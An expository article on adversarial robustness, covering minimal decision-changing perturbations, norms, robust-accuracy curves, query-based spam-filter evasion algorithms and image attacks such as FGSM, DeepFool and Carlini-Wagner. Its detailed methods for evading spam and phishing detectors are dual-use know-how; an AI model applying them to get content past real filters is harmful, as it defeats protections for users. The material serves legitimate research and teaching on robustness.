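# Adversarial robustness defined by the smallest decision-changing input, and how well the definition fits text, audio and other data

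## What counts as the smallest change that alters a decision

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered in this way that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. Researchers have built adversarial examples for systems including spam filters, image classifiers, speech recognisers and malware detectors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons for this research, including defending against real attackers, measuring how far machines still are from human abilities, and testing worst-case behaviour. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an adversary who looks for it may find it. These purposes require a measure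 of robustness, and a common one is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer.

### Classifiers, boundaries and true labels

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", or one of the digits 0 to 9. The input must be represented as an ordered list of numbers, called the input vector. A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 rows of 28 grey pixels, so its input vector holds 784 brightness values, and each possible input is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where regions with different labels meet.

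The true label is the correct answer for an input, whatever the classifier returns. People supply it for a photograph; for other data it may come from a known rule or from the process that generated the data. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) represent it with an oracle, a function that maps every input to its correct label, or to a "garbage" class if the input has none (random static is not a picture of any digit). Their broadest definition of an adversarial example is any deliberately made input on which the classifier and oracle disagree. But nobody has the oracle as a program, and consulting it usually means paying people to label inputs. Researchers therefore turned to a narrower definition, which restricts the attacker to small changes and replaces the oracle with an assumption.

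### The minimal perturbation and the robustness radius

Take a classifier f, an input x, and a change δ that someone adds to x, number by number. The minimal perturbation of x is the δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, by a measure still to be chosen. The robustness radius r(x) is the size of the minimal perturbation, which is the distance from x to the nearest part of the decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures size by straight-line distance and defines the robustness of the whole classifier as the average of r(x) over the data.

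Neither quantity involves the true label, so one can estimate the radius on unlabelled data, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. But for the same reason, a useless classifier can have an infinite radius. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input does, because it has no boundary. One therefore has to consider the radius together with the accuracy.

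High accuracy doesn't determine the radius either. In a toy task from Fawzi and colleagues, each image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also made very slightly brighter in the vertical images and darker by the same amount in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels and ignoring the line. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction also gets every image right. On four-pixel images with a brightness shift of 0.05, the average radius is 0.1 for the linear classifier and about 0.71 for the quadratic one. A barely visible change in brightness is enough to flip the linear classifier's decision, but the line itself has to change to flip the quadratic classifier's.

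Finding the smallest change exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. Search algorithms find a change that alters the decision, but it may not be the smallest, so its size is an upper bound on the true radius. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the decision, which makes that size a lower bound.

### Four measures of size

Most papers measure the size of a change in one of four ways. The table applies each measure to two changes to an MNIST image, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. The first change shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, and the second turns a single pixel from black to white.

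| Norm | What it measures | Faint wash | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 784 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 78.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length (root of the summed squares) | 2.8 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

(Researchers call ℓ0 a norm, though it is strictly a count.) The wash is a tenth the size of the single-pixel change under ℓ∞ but 78 times as large under ℓ1, so which change is smaller depends on the norm.

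Suppose a linear classifier takes two input values, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and returns "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The input (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so a change must lower the score by at least 5 to alter the decision. The smallest change that does this depends on the norm used to measure it.

In ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and so parallel to the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of distance along the path lowers the score by 5, and the radius is 1. The changed input is (1.4, 0.2), with score 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.

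In ℓ∞ only the largest single change counts, so changing the second value by as much as the first does not increase the distance. Lowering both values by t reduces the score by 7t, which gives a radius of 5/7. The changed input is (9/7, 2/7), with score 27/7 + 8/7 − 5 = 0.

In ℓ1, a unit of change counts the same whichever value it is applied to, so the smallest change alters only the value with the larger weight. Lowering the second value by 1 lowers the score by 4, so bringing the score from 5 to 0 takes a change of 5/4, which is the ℓ1 radius. The changed input is (2, −1/4), with score 6 − 1 − 5 = 0. Only one value changes, so the ℓ0 radius is 1.

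*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general rule for linear classifiers. The radius, or the size of the smallest change that alters the decision, is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector for ℓ2, by the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, or by the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. With hundreds of pixels, the sum of the absolute weights can get very large, which makes the ℓ∞ radius tiny. This effect is the core of the explanation of adversarial examples proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

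For any one linear classifier, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are fixed multiples of each other, so switching between these norms only rescales them. This is not true when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues place points at equal ℓ2 distance from a parabola and find that their ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances vary. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so a result in one norm may not hold in another.

The smallest ℓ1 change gives the input (2, −1/4), which could not exist if the two values were brightnesses or word counts, since these can't be negative. If values must be at least zero, the smallest ℓ1 change lowers the second value to 0 and the first by 1/3, giving (5/3, 0). The size of the change is then 4/3 instead of 5/4. So the radius depends on which inputs are allowed, as well as on the norm.

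### Fixed budgets and the curve of robust accuracy

Most evaluations fix a perturbation budget ε in advance. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

Robust accuracy presents the same information as the radius in a different form. For an input that the model classifies correctly, the first change of decision is also the first error. For an input that it already gets wrong, the radius is set to zero. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of inputs whose radius exceeds ε, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write it in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

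Suppose five inputs have radii 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0 (the ordinary accuracy), 60% at 0.75, 40% at 1.25, 20% at 2 and 0% from 3 on. Counting how many radii exceed each ε gives the whole curve, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this procedure for attacks that search for minimal perturbations. The curve also gives back the distribution of radii, because it drops at each radius. The area under it is 1.2, the mean of the five radii.

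A single point on the curve gives much less information. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked several CIFAR-10 models, including one trained on adversarial examples and one trained to minimise a provable bound on its error. The adversarially trained model had higher robust accuracy than the other at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 (62% against 57%), but lower at 4/255 (32% against 43%) and 8/255 (8% against 27%). A paper might reasonably report any of these budgets. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one has higher robust accuracy at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

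### The assumption about the true label

Robust accuracy counts a changed input as correctly classified if the model gives it the original input's label. The tester applies that label to every input within the budget without checking what the changed input shows. This is legitimate only under the label-preservation assumption, that no change within the budget alters the true label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) say in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* that this assumption underlies most practical work on robustness in computer vision.

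When an input changes, a model can fail in two ways. In a sensitivity failure, its decision changes although the true label does not. In an invariance failure, also called over-robustness, the true label changes but the decision does not.

The two-value classifier above can fail in both ways. Suppose the true label is "positive" exactly when the first value is greater than 1. The classifier is then correct at (2, 1). At (1.4, 0.2) the decision flips, but the true label is still "positive" because 1.4 is greater than 1, so this is a sensitivity failure. At (1, 1) the true label is "negative", but the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and the decision is still "positive", so this is an invariance failure. The decision and the true label both change at ℓ2 distance 1 from (2, 1), but the classifier still fails in both ways because they change in different directions.

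In ℓ1, the radius at (2, 1) is 5/4, but the true label changes at distance 1. A certificate that no ℓ1 change of size 1.2 or less alters the decision at (2, 1) would be valid, and robust accuracy at that budget would count the input as a success, even though the classifier must get (1, 1) wrong. A larger radius is therefore an improvement only up to the distance at which the true label changes.

For photographs, few people at first questioned whether a small change preserves the true label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows, and the perturbations they found were hard to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more specifically that because digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier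 should not respond to differences smaller than that. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover the budgets now in use. A budget of 8/255 is eight such steps, and the case for it depends on human eyesight. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, takes its budgets from earlier literature, on the assumption that the true label should stay the same within them.

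Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the customary budgets, and measured the smallest distance between images of different classes. On an ℓ∞ scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.27 for CIFAR-10, far above the customary budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), and 0.88 for MNIST, where the customary budget is up to 0.3. For a set of German traffic signs it was only 0.07, so MNIST's budget would be meaningless there. These distances are somewhat reassuring for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but they cover only the images in each collection. An image with a different true label may lie closer than any of those, and some do for handwritten digits.

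Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255, because the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word. Adding "not" to "the soup was good" changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect the geometric findings about images to carry over to language or tables only if the norm is a reasonable measure of how close two inputs are in those kinds of data.

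The numbers in a table are in different units. Adding 1 to an applicant's yearly income in dollars makes no practical difference, but adding 1 to the number of loans on which the applicant defaulted may well change the right decision. All four norms give these two changes the same size unless someone rescales the columns. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a norm on a table row measures only numerical closeness and doesn't guarantee that the row still means the same thing. For malware, Carlini and colleagues note that the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker can change as much of the file as they like, provided the program still does its damage.

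## Spam filters and the cheapest change that gets a message through

Spammers who alter an advertisement to get it past a filter have reason to alter it as little as possible, because each change may make it sell less. Researchers on spam filtering used this to define a smallest change, measured by what it costs the sender, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues published their barely visible changes to images.

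*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of those two frequencies, so it is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights for a message and blocks it if the total is above a threshold. This makes it a linear classifier, with each input usually 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent.

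Each change to a spam message has a cost for the sender, who gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. Dalvi and colleagues define the "minimum cost camouflage" of a message as the nearest message that the filter accepts. This is the minimal perturbation, with distance measured by cost instead of a norm. The sender uses the camouflage only if it costs less than the gain, because an advertisement that has been changed too much no longer sells the product. The gain therefore acts as a perturbation budget, with a justification that the usual budgets for images often lack.

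To find the camouflage, the sender has to choose the set of changes that lowers the score enough at the lowest total cost. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case exactly in a reasonable time. Rounding the scores makes the problem manageable, and the sender can make the answer as precise as they like.

The researchers tried this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the sender could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the sender could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms. A second filter, which took into account how the sender would choose the changes, missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. These figures are a best case for the defence, because the second filter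 knew the sender's costs and strategy exactly. When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding game, their strategies never settled. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, the sender stopped using them, and the filter then went back to treating them as innocent.

### Finding a cheap change by trial

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed that the sender starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can learn more about the filter only by sending test messages and seeing which ones it blocks.

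Their definitions rest on an adversarial cost function a(x), which gives the cost to the sender of using message x. The minimal adversarial cost for a filter c is the lowest cost of any message that gets through:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x that c accepts

If a(x) is the distance from a blocked message, the minimum cost is that message's robustness radius. Since the exact minimum may be hard to find, Lowd and Meek also define the set of accepted messages that cost at most k times the minimum. If the minimum is 10 changed words and k is 2, the set contains every accepted message with up to 20 changed words. They call a class of filters k-learnable, for a given class of cost functions, if some algorithm always finds a member of this set with polynomially many queries. This means the number of test messages grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number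 of features and the length of the filter's description.

Some filters are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a filter accepts only two messages, and the sender starts with the one that requires the larger change. The results of test messages don't point toward the other one, so the sender must either guess it by luck or search through exponentially many possibilities.

For most of their results, Lowd and Meek use a linear cost:

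a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|

Here x* is the message the sender would ideally send, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The total cost is a weighted ℓ1 norm, so removing the product's name can have a higher cost than removing another word. Costs are uniform if every aᵢ is 1. When each feature records only whether a word is present or absent, the uniform cost is the number of words changed, as in ℓ0.

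### A filter with four words

A filter might give weights to only four words and block any message that scores above 2. The sender's ideal message contains "free" and "pills", which give it a score of 6, so the sender has to lower the score by at least 4.

| Word | Weight | Possible change | Drop in score | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | +4 | remove | 4 | 10 |
| free | +2 | remove | 2 | 3 |
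| meeting | −2 | add | 2 | 1 |
| thesis | −1 | add | 1 | 1 |

If every change costs 1, the minimal cost is 1, because removing "pills" is enough to get the message through. But the advertisement then no longer names the product. With the unequal costs in the table's last column, removing "pills" costs 10, and the lowest-cost change that works is to remove "free" and add "meeting", for a total of 4. Adding both innocent words would cost only 2, but it lowers the score by 3, which isn't enough.

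So the minimal cost can change while the filter stays the same. It changes again if the sender discovers that readers still understand "pi11s". If that misspelling costs 2 and the filter doesn't recognise it, the minimal cost drops from 4 to 2.

### Two results for linear filters

Suppose the filter counts words, so that each added "meeting" lowers the score by 2. The sender's cheapest option is then to add "meeting" twice, at a cost of 2. If features can take any value, the sender can always achieve the minimal cost by changing only one, as with the ℓ1 radius of a linear classifier. When costs differ, the best feature to change is the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. The minimal cost is the required drop in score divided by this ratio.

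The sender doesn't know the weights, but can measure them. Starting from the blocked message, the sender changes one feature at a time to its value in the accepted message, until the decision flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The sender repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's two values to find a message almost exactly at the boundary, then moves a known distance away from it. From there, the sender varies each of the other features until the decision flips. The size of the change needed gives that feature's weight relative to the first one. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, for any ε above zero, with polynomially many queries.

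When a word is either present or absent, adding a second "meeting" has no effect, and one change may not be enough. Even finding out whether a word matters can be very hard. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 8 and four words, with weights 3, 5, 9 and 1/2. Whichever of the first three words are present, their weights add up to a whole number, so the fourth word can change the decision only if that total is exactly 8, as it is for 3 + 5. If the threshold is 10, no selection of the first three words gives the right total, and the fourth word never matters. With many words, finding this out means solving the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total. That problem is NP-complete, and Lowd and Meek use it to prove that deciding whether a word can ever change the decision is NP-complete too.

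But they also prove that these filters are 2-learnable under uniform costs, so the sender can always find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal one. It undoes any change that isn't needed for the filter to accept the message, and replaces two changes with one new one wherever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step works.

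In the four-word example, suppose the accepted message contains only "meeting" and "thesis". It differs from the ideal message in all four words. The sender can put "pills" back, which brings the score to 1, and then take out "thesis", which brings it to 2. Two changes from the ideal message remain, removing "free" and adding "meeting". The algorithm can replace both with a single change, removing "pills", so it ends with one change, which is the minimum.

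The proof that it never ends with more than twice the minimum is an averaging argument. Suppose the score has to drop by G, and m changes are enough to do it. The best of these must lower the score by at least G/m. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m changes, none of them among the m. It can't do without any of its changes, so if we leave one out, the rest lower the score by less than G in total. There are at least 2m of these left, enough for m pairs, so some pair lowers the score by less than G/m. But then the best of the m changes could replace that pair, and the algorithm would not have stopped. (If the two lists overlap, the same argument works on the changes that they don't share.)

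Both results can be true because the sender doesn't need to know which words matter. The word of weight 1/2 makes a difference only in one exact combination of other words, and a sender who never finds that combination can still get a message through with a few more changes than necessary. But the guarantee needs uniform costs. With the costs in the table, removing "pills" instead of removing "free" and adding "meeting" would raise the cost from 4 to 10.

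### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum-entropy filter, which is also linear but has weights fitted specifically to tell the two classes apart. Each used almost 290,000 features and blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated sender could add or obfuscate words from a fixed list, and each word counted as one change. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

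| Word list | Filter | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
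| 1,000 random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The worst result in any run was 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee. These figures exclude the runs in which the sender never found a first feature to work from, which made up 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

A spammer would probably rather have a list of words that works for many messages than send thousands of test messages to disguise one advertisement. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for such lists. When they used test messages to choose the words, adding 30 got half of the blocked spam past either filter. Without feedback, the same result took up to 150 words, chosen because they were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been adding them.

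The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam at the same false-alarm rate. But it was easier to get past, taking a median of 10 changes compared with 23 for naive Bayes, because it has more large weights. Its most negative weight alone can bring the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Linear filters are easy to attack, but later work reached similar results for other filters. Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers for which either the accepted or the blocked inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). They showed that a sender can find a change close to the smallest possible without first locating the decision boundary. Burago and Lowd, in *Automated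 Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, attacked a filter that classifies messages by their sequences of characters, and measured each change by the number of characters added. The median spam message needed only 11% more text to get through.

### What the sender loses

When researchers call a change to an image small, they usually mean that people would not notice it or that it does not change the image's true label. A spammer, by contrast, has little reason to care if readers notice twenty irrelevant words at the bottom of an advertisement, as long as they still buy the product.

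The cost can also replace the assumption that a change preserves the label. If removing the product's name costs more than the sender would gain, the sender won't remove it, so the altered message is still an advertisement and still spam. This works only if the costs reflect what the sender would actually lose. In the four-word example, the cheapest change under uniform costs produced a message without "pills" that may not be spam. The experiments used simple stand-ins for the sender's loss, such as one unit per word or a tenth of a unit per added character. Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Lowd and Meek measured how many sales a change would lose.

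### Which attackers need small changes

By 2018, more than fifty papers had proposed or studied defences against small changes, mostly to images, and many presented this as a security problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers are limited to small changes, and sorted attackers into five classes by what they are free to submit.

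| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that no person can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | an innocent-sounding advert that gives commands to a voice assistant |
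| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | a face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make inputs indistinguishable from the originals, and couldn't find a convincing one. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, but if that fails they can usually make a more visible change or start from a different input. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with strange cropping. Spammers who put their text in an image can make that image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. The criticism that such limits are unrealistic doesn't apply to all earlier work on spam, some of which limited the number of changed features but gave a realistic reason for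 doing so.

The usual example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be much easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker may not need to alter anything, because any classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs will eventually get one wrong if the attacker keeps submitting them. Many defences against small changes made these mistakes more common. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find and repeat, and small-change attacks produce errors very reliably.

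Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best available defence for MNIST, a classifier trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels, without limiting the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but robust accuracy was 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and typically found an error within six tries. Both kinds of change were larger than the classifier was meant to withstand, so neither result shows the defence failing within its limit. But an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable would have no reason to stay within that limit.

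Later evidence about real attackers points the same way, though there isn't much of it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had been unsure about, about 9,000 from July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been around for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) shows examples from a set of 100 such pages, including one with a blurry logo and an odd background pattern. This evidence leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have been unsure about them. It is also hard to know whether the attackers chose these features to evade the detector.

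Apruzzese and colleagues prefer to measure attacks by all the resources they require, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Counting queries, as Lowd and Meek did, can therefore miss much of what an attack requires.

People who misuse chat models aren't limited to small edits either, because any input might draw out a harmful answer, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*.

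Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that small-change tests don't match real threats well, and that passing them doesn't make a model safe from realistic attackers. But they argue that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, because an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one. This is convincing when the attacker controls the input directly, as with an image file. It is weaker for malware, where a tiny change to the numbers a detector receives may not correspond to any working program.

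Gilmer and colleagues also accept that the mistakes these tests reveal are worth studying and removing, even without considering attackers. Small changes are convenient to test because researchers assume they leave the correct label unchanged, and so can try a model on any number of new images without paying people to label them. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that solving this easily measured problem would help with harder ones. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences worked by training directly against the changes used in the test, and their robustness did not seem to carry over to other kinds of change.

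## The first searches for the smallest change to an image

A spammer can measure a linear filter's weights and use them to calculate a small change. This doesn't work on neural networks, because they pass an image through several layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function after each layer, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for the smallest change as a numerical optimisation problem, and later methods mostly differ in how they solve it.

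### From a condition to a penalty

For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the shortest change r that makes the network return l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this for every wrong label and keeping the shortest result gives the minimal perturbation. The condition on the label makes the problem hard. A label stays the same throughout a region and jumps at the boundary, so a small trial change usually has no effect on it and gives no hint of where the boundary lies. The network's loss for label l is more helpful. It is a number that falls as the network gives l a higher probability, and it varies continuously with the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

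minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c sets the penalty for a larger change. If c is too high, the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes but r is longer than necessary. The researchers solved the problem for a series of values of c to find the shortest change that worked. For each value they used L-BFGS, a standard minimization algorithm that uses its earlier steps to estimate the function's curvature. This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but a neural network's loss isn't.

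They tried the method on MNIST digits, on the ImageNet photograph classifier AlexNet, and on a car detector built on a network trained on about 10 million YouTube images. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried. They measured each change by its root mean square over the pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The average for AlexNet was 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, it was 0.058, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. The largest average on MNIST was 0.14, for a linear classifier trained with a heavy penalty on large weights. However, that classifier got 20% of unaltered test digits wrong, compared with 1.6% for the network.

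Random noise does much less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the changes found by the search, made the digits hard to read, but the classifier still got about half right.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that digits altered to fool one network fooled a network of a different size, trained on the same 30,000 digits, 26% of the time. They fooled a network of the original size, trained on 30,000 different digits, 5.9% of the time, not far above its 2.1% error rate on unaltered digits. When the researchers enlarged the changes from 0.062 to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of digits. These results would make sense if the networks have similar but not identical boundaries. A minimal perturbation barely crosses the boundary of the network it was made for, so it fails on any network whose boundary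 is slightly further away in that direction.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these results could be explained without any exotic property of neural networks, because linear classifiers have the same weakness. If each pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the score. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the total increase is εmn.

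Suppose an MNIST classifier has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.005. Changing all 784 by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The chosen directions are therefore 28 times as effective as random ones, although the largest single change is 0.1 in both cases. The advantage grows with the number of pixels. (The total shift grows too, provided that the average weight doesn't shrink as the number of pixels rises.)

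Neural networks aren't linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear close to the image. The gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights, since it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε:

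x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, this is the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ budget. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They justified this large budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper and that people can still read the altered digits. On an ImageNet photograph, a change the size of one step in an 8-bit image altered the decision of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

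The fact that such a crude method works at all is good evidence for the linear explanation. Carlini and Wagner (2016) later found more direct evidence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. As they moved in a straight line from an image to its altered version, the network's score for the wrong label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

But the sign method moves every pixel by an amount ε chosen beforehand, rather than looking for the smallest change. Even pixels that hardly affect the decision move by the full ε.

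### DeepFool's repeated approximations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the same linear approximation to estimate the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with weights w and score f(x), the shortest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This is the perpendicular step to the boundary, which in the earlier two-value example led from (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2).

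For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the score at the current image and takes the step that the formula gives. Because the real boundary is curved, this step usually doesn't land on it. DeepFool then computes the gradient at the new point and steps again, repeating until the label changes, which typically took fewer than three steps. With more than two labels, it does the calculation for each wrong label and steps towards the one whose approximate boundary is nearest. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

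Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the length of each change as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length. For the sign method, they used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Sign method | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
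| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not run |

The figures in brackets are the times for one image. DeepFool was far faster than L-BFGS, and its changes were slightly smaller. The sign method was the fastest, but its changes were 5 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the table uses ℓ2 and the sign method was designed for ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, DeepFool's changes were still smaller, by a factor of about two to three.

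### Carlini and Wagner's search

Carlini and Wagner re-examined each part of the penalty method. They moved the constant to the other term, so they minimised ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), where g measures how far the image still is from getting the target label. They compared seven choices for g. The best gave changes about a third as large as the worst, which was the loss that earlier researchers had used.

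The problem with that loss is its uneven gradient. When a network gives nearly all the probability to one label, the probability of any other label is almost zero and hardly responds to small changes in the image. In one of their tests, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the altered one. The search therefore needs an enormous c to move away from the original image. Once the gradient grows, the same c gives the target label so much weight that the size of the change has almost no effect on the search.

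They got better results from the logits, the scores that the network computes just before converting them into probabilities. Their margin loss is

g(x′) = max(highest logit of any other label − logit of the target label, 0)

If the current label has a logit of 5 and the target has 2, the margin loss is 3. The loss reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and from then on the search's objective depends only on the size of the change.

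Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Cutting off values outside this range can leave the search stuck, because small adjustments to a value far past the limit don't change the resulting pixel. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range for any w.

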